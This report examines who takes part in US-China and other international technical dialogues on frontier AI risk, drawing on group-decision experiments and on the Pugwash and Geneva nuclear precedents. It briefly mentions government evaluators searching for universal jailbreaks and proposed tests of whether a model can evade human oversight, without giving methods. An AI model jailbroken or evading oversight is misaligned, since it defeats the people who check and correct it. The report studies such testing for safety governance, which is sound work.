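# Who takes part in international technical dialogues on frontier AI risk

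## What technical AI risk dialogues are and who could take part

A technical dialogue on AI risk is a meeting, or a series of meetings, in which experts from several countries work on a specific technical question rather than negotiating policy. They might ask how to test whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, or how serious an accident has to be before one government warns another. These dialogues usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States and China are among the leaders in building such models, and their relationship is strained. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide for organisers, argues that this makes dialogues between people from the two countries especially valuable, since safety cooperation between them is unlikely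 to start by itself. The guide's main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957 on.

A summit is bigger and more public than a technical dialogue. Shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, a speaker at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, expected more than 100 representatives of governments, companies and civil society. A gathering of that size can issue a declaration but can hardly work through the design of a test. In a treaty negotiation, governments send delegates who speak under instructions. The organiser of an unofficial technical dialogue picks individuals, who speak for themselves, and so can choose the mix of people.

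A written expert report pools its contributors' knowledge without bringing them together to solve a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) has senior advisers from many countries, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead authors, compared it to the work of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. Such a report can inform governments of what researchers already know, but it gives an American engineer no occasion to ask a Chinese engineer how a particular test works.

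### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats sort talks into tracks, according to whether officials take part. Track 1 is official: governments talk to governments, as the United States and China first did about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a meeting that Xu and Sun, in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, describe. Track 1.5 puts officials and outside experts at the same table, with the officials attending in an unofficial capacity; this is the definition that USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, uses. The US-China Political Dialogue in Beijing in November 2026 roughly fits. Chinese government agencies, think tanks and universities took part alongside American party representatives and business people, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). (Its subject was the general relationship, not AI, and Anews does not use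 the label.)

Track 2 dialogues do not include government officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, a participant, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue lets experts explore where US and Chinese policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" about whatever comes of it.

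Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, an account by a charity that has funded several US-China dialogues, treats Tracks 1.5 and 2 as a spectrum rather than distinct categories. Participants on both sides tend to brief their governments even when no official attended, and Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. Talks can also change track. Those that produced the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

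### How a dialogue runs

The organiser sets the agenda, chooses and invites participants, and runs the meeting. It starts by choosing a problem, and Guest and colleagues advise a narrow one because participants who try to cover every harm from AI will treat each superficially. Some people in the field told Founders Pledge that meeting at all matters much more than the topic. The charity agrees only when it comes to building trust.

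Secrecy limits the choice of topics. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants might spread information about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, or reveal how capable their own side's systems already are. The topic also has to suit the people the organiser can convene. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) proposes that meetings of scientists discuss how AI could help make AI safer, and that an existing dialogue between Yale Law School and Chinese legal scholars discuss new methods of governance.

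A dialogue also needs a funder. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 per session, which covers a week of hotel and conference rooms and briefings before and after. The source of the money affects who will come. Guest and colleagues note that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. They recommend funding from foundations without strong party ties or a hawkish or dovish reputation.

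When choosing whom to invite, Guest and colleagues look for people who know the subject, will keep to the meeting's norms, have connections to the institutions that the dialogue should influence, and are ready to look beyond official positions. Before the meeting, the organiser can circulate papers, along with a glossary because some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese. Founders Pledge suggests that if one side keeps bringing long research reports, the other may start its own research to avoid the embarrassment of having none. Official talks need preparation just as much. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the Biden administration's one AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

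At the meeting, participants divide their time between a full plenary and smaller working groups. When the plenary gets stuck, the organiser can hand the question to a working group with the right expertise. Guest and colleagues borrow an example from Peter Jones, who has written about Track 2 dialogues and has long experience of running them. He suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock in the larger group because they have their work in common. For a working group on biological tests, the organiser therefore needs to invite biologists from both sides, since a lone specialist would have no counterpart to work with. A good deal also happens outside the sessions. Founders Pledge reports that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal part and may speak more candidly in side conversations.

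Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule for these meetings. Under the Rule, participants are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else who attended. Guest and colleagues favour keeping secret who said what, but are unsure about keeping secret who attended. Secrecy about attendance makes it safer for some people to take part, but deprives others of the credibility they could gain from being there. As a compromise, they suggest publishing some of the names. An attendance record, meaning a published list of participants, delegates or signatories, may therefore leave some people out deliberately.

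Afterwards the organiser may issue a readout, a public statement of what the meeting discussed or agreed. One from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by scientists, described AI safety as "a global public good" (reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). A joint readout lets people in each country see that experts in the other share their worry, and Guest and colleagues hope that this weakens the belief that a rival would not reciprocate safety measures. Some readouts give only one side's account. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the pledge of greater cooperation on AI came from the Chinese readout, and Washington had not yet published its own when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

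In the last step, follow-up, which practitioners call "transfer", participants take the results to people who can act on them. USIP mentions confidential briefings and memos for officials, and speeches and op-eds for the public. Founders Pledge adds a debriefing in which the organiser and participants go over claims that may have been false or exaggerated. It does not recommend funding dialogues with no link to policymaking, and suggests that a scientific conference may be a better place if the aim is only to solve a technical problem.

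### What each group knows or controls

Academic AI scientists know the published research and can usually discuss it without needing an employer's permission. Many already work with colleagues abroad. US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Xu and Sun expect scientists to make talks less political and steer them towards benchmarks and testing protocols. Academics mostly lack access to unreleased models and a say in whether a company releases them.

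Company engineers and safety researchers know how their firm trained a model, what went wrong in testing and which safeguards would be practical, but their employers decide whether they take part. AI is "a private sector invention" with a lot of help from academia, as Edelman put it, so no state has a monopoly on it. Companies already pool some of this knowledge. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described in Communications of the ACM how it consults members such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, especially for biological and cyber hazards. Company staff could also give away the most. Guest and colleagues warn of capability diffusion, the unintended spread of knowledge about how to build more capable systems, and expect employers who fear it to be less willing to let their staff attend.

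Government evaluators work for state bodies that test AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one kind, testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. According to Digital Watch's summary, Clare said that the UK institute once needed minutes to find one and now needs several hours for the latest models. Evaluators can compare models from different developers and have direct access to a government. Because they are state employees, adding them to a Track 2 meeting makes it Track 1.5.

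Biosecurity experts can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make or spread a pathogen, or only repeats a textbook. AI scientists can score a model's answers against a key, but they need these experts to write it. Cybersecurity experts make the same kind of judgement about attacks on computer systems. They also have practice in responding to incidents, which includes confirming an attack and deciding whom to tell and how soon. According to Edelman, Washington and Beijing both worry that non-state actors will use AI for biological or cyber attacks, so the rival governments share an interest in these risks.

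Chip and verification specialists know what an outsider can check. Founders Pledge points out that the hardware behind software may leave detectable traces, even though a satellite cannot photograph the software itself. These specialists can say how much a count of chips would prove about the models a country is training. Pugwash participants made a similar contribution when they proposed unmanned seismic detectors to distinguish secret nuclear tests from earthquakes.

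Security-policy specialists, many of them former officials or military officers, know what their governments might accept and can pass ideas on to old colleagues. They may be the group most often present at these dialogues. Xu and Sun wrote in 2024 that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, but gave no count.

Civil society groups and experts from third countries seldom control a frontier model, but they know more about how AI affects people far from the companies that build it. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* summarises discussions that included a warning that too much emphasis on frontier risks could obscure harms on the ground. Brookings (2025) opened a webinar on the subject by blaming the dominance of Western perspectives for systems that perform poorly in diverse environments. Guest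 and colleagues argue that inviting third countries may also help diplomatically by making the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. However, agreement is harder with more parties. Besides the United States and China, the ten countries that produce the most AI research are all clear US allies except India, so a wider guest list could look skewed against China.

### Matching problems with expertise

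Few problems need all of these people. The table below is an analytical aid based on what each group knows or controls. Nobody has tested it against the results of real meetings.

| Technical problem | Groups it needs most | What they would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse tests: can a model help someone cause an outbreak? | Biosecurity experts, government evaluators, company safety researchers | Realistic tasks and a judgement of which answers are dangerous; methods that work across models; knowledge of the safeguards |
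| Incident notification: when and how should one country warn another? | Cybersecurity experts, company engineers, security-policy specialists | Practice in confirming and describing an incident; the first evidence of it; knowledge of who would receive a warning and how they might read it |
| Loss-of-control tests: can a model evade human oversight? | Academic AI scientists, company safety researchers, government evaluators | Theories of how this could happen; access to models and training records; independent repetition of the tests |
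| Verification of an agreement: can each side check that the other complies? | Chip and verification specialists, cybersecurity experts, company engineers, security-policy specialists | Signs that an inspector can observe; ways to protect secrets during a check; knowledge of how data centres run; a sense of what intrusion states would tolerate |

Incident notification is the most pressing of the four. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious AI incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Security-policy specialists could decide who responds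 to alerts, but they would need engineers and cybersecurity experts to determine what counts as an incident.

Even the right experts may not be able to speak freely. IAPS considers the technical details of tests for oversight evasion suitable for Track 2 talks, but it does not list the details of biological tests. A biosecurity expert may therefore have to describe the general method and leave out the specific tasks.

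### What kind of evidence exists

No study found so far measures how the mix of people in a technical dialogue affects its results. Such a study would need many comparable meetings, complete lists of participants and an agreed measure of success, and many of the lists are confidential. The available evidence is indirect and consists of theory and experiments on groups, histories of nuclear and biotechnology meetings, attendance records, reports from specialist meetings, studies of what rivals can discuss, and practitioners' advice. Attendance records can show who came but not what difference they made. Historical cases can reveal a plausible mechanism, but they don't prove that it would work for AI. Research on unofficial dialogues in general helps only a little. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reviews the evidence from peacebuilding and offers a model of which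 form of dialogue suits which circumstances. Founders Pledge cites an estimate by Tobias Böhmelt that mediation on several tracks is 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone, but calls this weak evidence because the conflicts that attract unofficial talks may differ from others in other ways. Guest and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed guide on AI, drew on past events, the Track 2 literature and their own judgement, and they acknowledge limited experience with safety dialogues.

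## Theory and group experiments on why the mix of experts matters

Nobody has measured how the mix of participants affects a technical dialogue, so the case for a mixed group starts with an argument about what a dialogue can lose when some people are missing. It can lose knowledge if nobody in the room can tell that the group has misstated its problem, access if nobody can test the answer on real models, and influence if nobody can get a government or company to put the answer into practice. It can also lose legitimacy if people outside the room reject the answer because they had no part in it.

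More of one thing does not make up for a lack of another. An extra professor of computer science adds knowledge but no access to an unreleased model, and an engineer with access may have no way to reach a minister. (When the people who understand the models and the people with power to decide are different people, the result is an expertise-authority gap.)

Arms control has also needed technical experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could not check compliance until technical experts developed a detector that told the warheads apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no equivalent instrument, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control diplomats on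 military AI. They also point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Organizers of a Cold War meeting could therefore find people with access to the technology among government scientists, whereas most people with access to frontier AI work at companies.

On legitimacy, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that including a wider range of scientists at summits would increase buy-in. The claim is plausible, but the article supports it with examples rather than measurements.

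### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) offered a theory of how experts come to influence governments. He argued that when leaders do not understand the technical side of a problem, states work out their interests by turning to an epistemic community, "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy.

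The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but Haas requires them to share four things. They hold the same basic values, which give them a reason to act. They agree on what causes the problem, and therefore on how a policy would help. They accept the same standards for judging whether a claim is valid. They apply their skills to the same practical problems, presumably because they believe this will improve human welfare.

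The process starts when a government cannot tell what a policy will achieve, partly because the outcome depends on what other governments do. Experts supply an interpretation of how the problem works, which helps the government more than raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. They may tell officials directly where the national interest lies, or explain the problem so that officials can work it out. If experts in several countries give the same explanation, their governments are more likely to choose policies that fit together. The influence lasts longer if members of the expert community gain positions in ministries and international secretariats.

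For a technical dialogue, this means an American and a Chinese participant might give their governments the same account of what a dangerous test result looks like. That would be useful even if the two governments didn't trust each other.

The studies in Haas's special issue looked for such effects in ozone protection, whaling, nuclear arms control and other fields. They compared policy in one country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. These comparisons are better evidence than a single success story, but they test whether experts mattered at all and provide little evidence about which experts mattered. Haas concluded from G. John Ikenberry's study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". He also accepted that the distribution of power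 between states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. Frontier AI is hardly removed from politics, so a good mix of experts may still achieve little if relations between their governments are bad enough.

Later work leaves the question of composition open. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticizes most researchers for applying the idea narrowly to groups of scientists and examining single cases. Their studies therefore offer little evidence about meetings that bring scientists together with company engineers and state evaluators.

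Haas's definition even gives an organiser some reason to avoid a mixed meeting. A biologist may want to see what people can do in a laboratory before believing that a model is dangerous, while an AI engineer may be satisfied with a benchmark score. Without a shared standard of validity, they are not yet a community by Haas's definition. In *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of American arms-control experts from the same special issue, Adler (1992) found that the community consisted of several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals. This suggests that a mixed dialogue might manage with that much agreement, but it would need time to find the common ground.

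### A worked example: a shared biological test

Experts from two countries might want to design a shared test of whether an AI model helps novices misuse biology. They would need safe tasks that reflect the real difficulty, a fair comparison with what novices can do without the model, models to test, and someone in each country to run the test and act on the result. In this hypothetical example, any kind of expert who is missing is missing entirely, which makes the effects clearer than they would be in practice.

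Suppose first that no biosecurity experts take part. The AI scientists can write questions and score the answers, but they cannot tell whether a high score means dangerous help or textbook knowledge. They also cannot tell whether the questions miss the point at which novices usually fail, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. The two countries could repeat the test, agree on the results, and both be wrong about the risk, because the group lacks knowledge it needs and its members would find that hard to notice.

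A group with biosecurity experts and no company engineers can write a sound test, but may be able to run it only on publicly available products. If such a product refuses to answer, the model might lack the knowledge, or a safeguard might have blocked the answer. To find out which, the group needs a version without the safeguards and someone who can tell whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. Access is less of a problem when developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because outsiders can then run the model themselves.

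Without government evaluators, the companies can still run the test, but each one assesses its own models. Officials in the other country have little reason to believe a good result, and no public body at home has committed to act on a bad one. The dialogue mainly loses influence, along with some legitimacy. This is probably the easiest of the three absences to repair afterwards, because other participants can brief an evaluator who was not there, while a test that measures the wrong things is harder to fix.

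Legitimacy can fail even when all three groups attend. If the biologists all come from one country, experts in the other country may see the test as an inspection of their models on the first country's terms. Third countries may object that an outbreak would reach them too and that nobody asked them what level of risk was acceptable.

A dialogue can easily lack one group of experts even when each group is likely to be present. Suppose a problem needs four kinds of knowledge, and each is present with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all four are present is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each of two countries has to supply all four, the chance falls to 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

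The figure of 0.8 is invented, and it is unrealistic to assume that the groups attend independently. One organiser invites everybody, using one set of contacts, and a diplomatic crisis or a visa problem can keep several groups away at once. When absences coincide like this, the chance of a complete meeting rises above 41%. The chance falls below 41% if one group's presence keeps another away, for instance if a company withdraws its engineers because government evaluators are coming. If each of the four groups still attends 80% of the time, the chance that all four attend can range from 20%, if no two groups ever miss the same meeting, to 80%, if they always miss the same ones. The calculation also counts a meeting with three of the four groups as a failure, though such a meeting might still be useful.

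### What groups do with what their members know

A mix of experts helps only if they tell each other what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. The experimenter divides the facts among group members so that each person's share points to the wrong choice, and only the combined facts show the right one.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. They wrote 16 facts about each. Candidate A was the best, with eight points in his favour, while B and C had four each. All three had four points against them. In some groups, every student read everything. In others, each student read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, so B or C looked better. Together, the four members of each group still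 had all the facts. The experimenters warned the students that others might have information they lacked. Each student stated a preference in private, then the group discussed the candidates and chose one.

Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions and if anything made them slightly worse. In one version of the divided condition, the share of students who preferred A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% afterwards. After talking, the students remembered more of the good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand.

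Stasser and Titus give two reasons for this. People argue for what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance, because it stays out only if nobody mentions it. In the biological test, everyone may have seen the same published scores, while only one biologist knows that the tasks leave out the hard part.

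Stasser and Titus also expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, but splitting support between B and C in another version of the divided condition did not help. All seven groups that found the right answer despite the divided facts included at least two members who already favoured A. This comparison was unplanned and rests on only seven groups, but it suggests that a lone specialist with an unwelcome fact will struggle to persuade a group.

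Two meta-analyses support the finding. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. The correlation between sharing information and performing well was 0.42 (on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship), and it rose to 0.50 for information that some members had lacked. Yet groups strongly favoured what everyone already knew. The correlation measuring this preference was 0.69, and it would have been near zero if groups had spent equal time on both kinds of information. The other meta-analysis, by Lu and colleagues, covered 65 hidden-profile studies and is cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members.

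Motivation alone does not solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the worse option most of the time even though their members had the same goals and money at stake. Disclosing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave people partial information and then a written record of a discussion that included all the facts. They hardly ever found the right answer, which suggests that people discount facts that contradict what they already believe.

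Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when discussions were structured and when the question had a demonstrably correct answer rather than being a matter of judgement. An organiser could therefore first ask whether novices do better with the model than without it, and then ask whether the risk is acceptable. Cooperative groups also shared more, but most of those studies could not establish whether cooperation led to sharing or the other way round. Familiarity may matter too. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a mystery to solve. Groups whose members knew each other did better than strangers when the clues were divided, but strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. This supports holding a series of meetings rather than a single event, at least when the participants have different expertise.

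### How far the laboratory resembles a dialogue

Students in these experiments may forget to mention a candidate's good point, but most of the groups are small, meet once and have no reason to hide anything. *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, a review of the same research, questions the usual assumption that group members cooperate. In a dialogue between rivals, participants may deliberately withhold information because they have orders to keep quiet or an employer's secrets to protect. They could therefore share even less than the students did.

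Other differences favour the dialogue. Participants usually know who the biologist is and can ask her a direct question, whereas the students were not labelled by what they knew. Dialogue participants can also read papers beforehand, continue the discussion at dinner or at the next meeting, and leave without having picked one of three options. Stasser and Titus limit their conclusion to unstructured discussion in which the group must reach a consensus. It therefore applies more closely to a dialogue that has to agree on a joint statement by the last afternoon than to one that spends its time comparing test methods.

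The experiments are therefore good evidence that a group does not always use what its members know, but the 18% and the factor of eight are not reliable estimates for a meeting of scientists and officials.

### Broad or narrow meetings

There is a serious case against mixing many kinds of people. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups of similar people shared somewhat more information than varied ones, with a correlation of 0.22. Size is also a problem. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups in hidden-profile studies typically talk for longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on what everyone already knows, but don't necessarily make better decisions. In a dialogue on AI, each additional engineer also increases the risk of capability diffusion.

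Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, argues that the international AI summits cover so many issues, from bias to catastrophe, that participants talk past each other. He wants more meetings on narrow themes, where agreement should come more easily. By contrast, New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) calls for additional dialogues with civil society, universities, policymakers and business. It appeared as technical experts from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies, first met in November 2024. New America drew loosely on Pugwash, an awkward precedent for a broad meeting because the first Pugwash conference consisted of 22 scientists from ten nations.

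A dialogue can cover a narrow subject and still include a wide range of people, which resolves much of this dispute. Hung wants to divide the subjects among specialised groups but keep a balanced mix of participants in each. The biological test is a narrow subject that needs at least three professions. Two biosecurity experts, two company engineers and two government evaluators from each of two countries make twelve people, which is far smaller than a summit and still gives every specialist a colleague in the same field. A larger meeting could get much the same benefit by splitting into working groups.

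Easy agreement is also a poor sign of success. In the experiment by Stasser and Titus, 31 groups began with most or all of their members behind one candidate, and 30 of them chose that candidate, even when the facts they held between them favoured someone else. Varied groups share less of their information, which is a real disadvantage, but a group of similar people may share everything and still lack the fact that matters. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that the teams with the most to gain from sharing information do the least of it. That is a reason to run discussions better more than to make teams more uniform.

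The objection is stronger when a dialogue is mainly meant to build trust. If two governments have barely spoken about AI, a few people with similar backgrounds may make more progress than a carefully balanced group of strangers. They can bring in other experts once they have a technical question to answer.

A group of twelve cannot have much legitimacy, however well the organiser chooses its members. Hung proposes that narrow meetings pass their conclusions back to the large forums, where more countries and groups can respond. Chatham House warns that scientists can bring political bias and that policymakers can use supposedly independent experts for their own ends. Both can happen in meetings of any size, and countries that first see the shared test at a summit may suspect both. They are more likely to accept the test if its designers are still willing to change it.

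## Historical evidence from nuclear and biotechnology meetings

Scientists from rival countries have met before to discuss dangerous technologies, and the histories of those meetings give some idea of how the choice of participants matters outside the laboratory. The Pugwash Conferences are the best-known precedent. The Geneva talks on detecting nuclear tests were closer to a strictly technical dialogue, and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering is the usual example of researchers writing safety rules for their own field.

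### The Pugwash Conferences

In 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists, that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists met at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, including four from the Soviet Union, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020) in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the introduction to a collection of histories. Anne Eaton (1957), the hostess, also told her father in a letter that four Soviets had flown in. But the conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957) has only 20 signatures. Six are from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two from Britain, and one each from Australia, Austria, Canada, China, France and Poland. The signatures are therefore an incomplete record of attendance,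 missing two people, one of them Soviet.

Most of the signatories were physicists, but the geneticist Hermann Muller, the cancer researcher Antoine Lacassagne and the Harvard law professor David Cavers also signed. No government sent a negotiator. In their statement, the signatories acknowledged that scientists have special competence only on technical questions. One committee made its own estimate of the harm from fallout. It judged the danger from past tests small compared with natural hazards, and put the radiation hazard of a nuclear war at thousands of times that of the tests. On weapons control, the signatories called for less tension between nations and an "adequate control system", but they didn't describe one. This difference in detail is consistent with the group's knowledge of radiation and lack of authority over weapons, although four days was also too short to design an inspection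 system.

The founders of Pugwash claimed that scientists share a common language and can set politics aside. Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation for many years, said participants came "representing nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, and think the leaders mostly knew the ideals were unattainable. Participants took positions along national lines at every meeting, especially during Cold War crises. The myths were still useful because they gave scientists a reason to attend, and to stay when meetings turned hostile. The founders' similar backgrounds also helped. Many were physicists of about the same age who had built their careers in the 1930s, and some already knew one another.

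Soviet participants had much closer ties to their government than Western ones did. Fabian Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* recounts that soon after the manifesto appeared, the Communist Party decided that some Soviet scientists should take part. Officials picked people they considered reliable and briefed them before and after each conference. A KGB interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was always present, which affected what the Soviet members could say, although they could sometimes talk more freely on a walk with a trusted colleague. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, by contrast, were political outsiders at home.

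This imbalance had advantages. Soviet scientists could take ideas straight to the Kremlin, while Western scientists could criticise their governments but might struggle to get a hearing from them. The Western leaders valued their Soviet colleagues' access. Guest and colleagues expect a similar imbalance between Chinese and American participants in AI dialogues. They do not want to exclude anyone for that reason, but note that it may limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret their statements.

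Pugwash had to change whom it invited to get a hearing in Washington and London. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), a study of the conferences' first patron, quotes a 1959 letter in which Rabinowitch separated two aims that the organisers had been pursuing together. One was to rouse the world's scientists and the public, which Pugwash could do whether or not governments found it respectable. The other was to carry messages between governments, which needed the trust of people in power. For the second aim, he wanted participants such as Amrom Katz, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, and Frederick Seitz, NATO's scientific adviser. He thought the private meetings could do without the Nobel laureates Linus Pauling and Cecil Powell, because they put their convictions ahead of the establishment's trust.

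The organisers sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. Most Western respondents preferred small meetings on specific problems, whereas the overwhelming majority of Soviet respondents wanted large public ones. The survey is poor evidence of what scientists thought, because only 20% of the Western scientists replied and the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part, where 83% replied. But it does show that the two sides had different ideas of what the meetings were for. Pugwash moved towards Rabinowitch's second aim. In the early 1960s Western governments began sending people to the conferences, and participants came to include Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner from the United States and Solly Zuckerman from Britain.

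The difficulty of recruiting such people had already delayed a meeting. The organisers planned a conference in Moscow for April 1960 and wanted an American delegation to match the strong Soviet one. They were looking for "people favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well", but too few accepted, so Rotblat moved the conference to September. That summer several Americans withdrew because they feared attacks at home during the presidential campaign, and Rotblat postponed it again until after the election. Sachse suggests that a conference in April might have helped resolve disagreements about monitoring a test ban before the Paris summit in May. This is speculative, since the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. The delays are well documented, and they came partly from the organisers' insistence on matching delegations, which let the more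 reluctant side determine the date.

Visa refusals are harder to establish. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who provided Pugwash's early funding, told reporters that the 1960 meeting would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three American members of the organising committee contradicted him in print, writing that nobody had explored an American venue and that the Soviet members had offered to host because every earlier conference had been in the West. Eaton's remark is therefore not evidence that Washington refused visas, though he may have been right that it would have.

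Eaton's money had been a problem from the start. In 1955 he offered to finance the conference if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, and Russell's circle refused the condition. They accepted two years later, after the Suez crisis prevented them from meeting in New Delhi. Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, and his office supplied the secretaries, who processed nearly 1,000 pages at the second. The 1959 meeting at Baden, near Vienna, which the organisers ran without him, went less well. Rotblat blamed poor organisation.

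Eaton, who had paid for conferences, talked to the press as if Pugwash were his. He ran his own retreats under the same name, praised Nikita Khrushchev and attacked American foreign policy, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. Newspapers mistook his opinions for the scientists'. The American members feared for their reputations, and Rabinowitch believed that the association put off other American donors. That autumn he and two colleagues announced that Eaton would no longer pay for conferences and could attend only as a guest. Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet member of the committee, saw no great danger and thought a competent press officer could correct the false impressions. The damage was therefore mainly on the American side. Nobody can say how many American scientists stayed away because of Eaton, since many had reason to avoid Moscow in an election year anyway.

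Accounts also differ on what Pugwash achieved. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents Pugwash as a model for scientists worried about AI and credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements. A profile on the Nobel Prize website, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, attributes such influence to the participants' standing at home, since many were or later became government advisers. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious. Participants did much of their business by word of mouth to protect confidentiality, and many nuclear archives remain closed, so historians can rarely trace an idea from a conference to a treaty. Pugwash provides good evidence that the choice of participants affected who would come and who would listen, but weaker evidence that the conferences changed policy.

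### Detecting nuclear tests: Geneva in 1958 and after

None of the people who signed the 1957 statement was a seismologist, but the hardest technical question about a test ban turned out to be how to tell a secret underground nuclear test from an earthquake. In July and August 1958, a Conference of Experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect such violations. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent experts from the West, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania sent experts from the East. It was a Track 1 meeting because the experts were government delegates, but most were scientists and their task was technical.

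At the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests, both sides brought people who understood earthquakes. The American advisers included the seismologists Frank Press and Carl Romney, and a geophysicist, Yevgeny Fedorov, led the Soviet delegation. The main imbalance was political, because a senior Soviet diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, sat with the Soviet scientists, while the Western side, led by the Bell Laboratories physicist James Fisk, had no diplomat of similar rank.

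To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied largely on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. The method requires stations in several directions to record a first movement strong enough to stand out from the background noise.

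The experts agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most earthquakes equivalent to underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 doubtful events a year for inspectors to investigate. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban. Few meetings of scientists have had such a quick effect, and the experts' official status is a likely reason.

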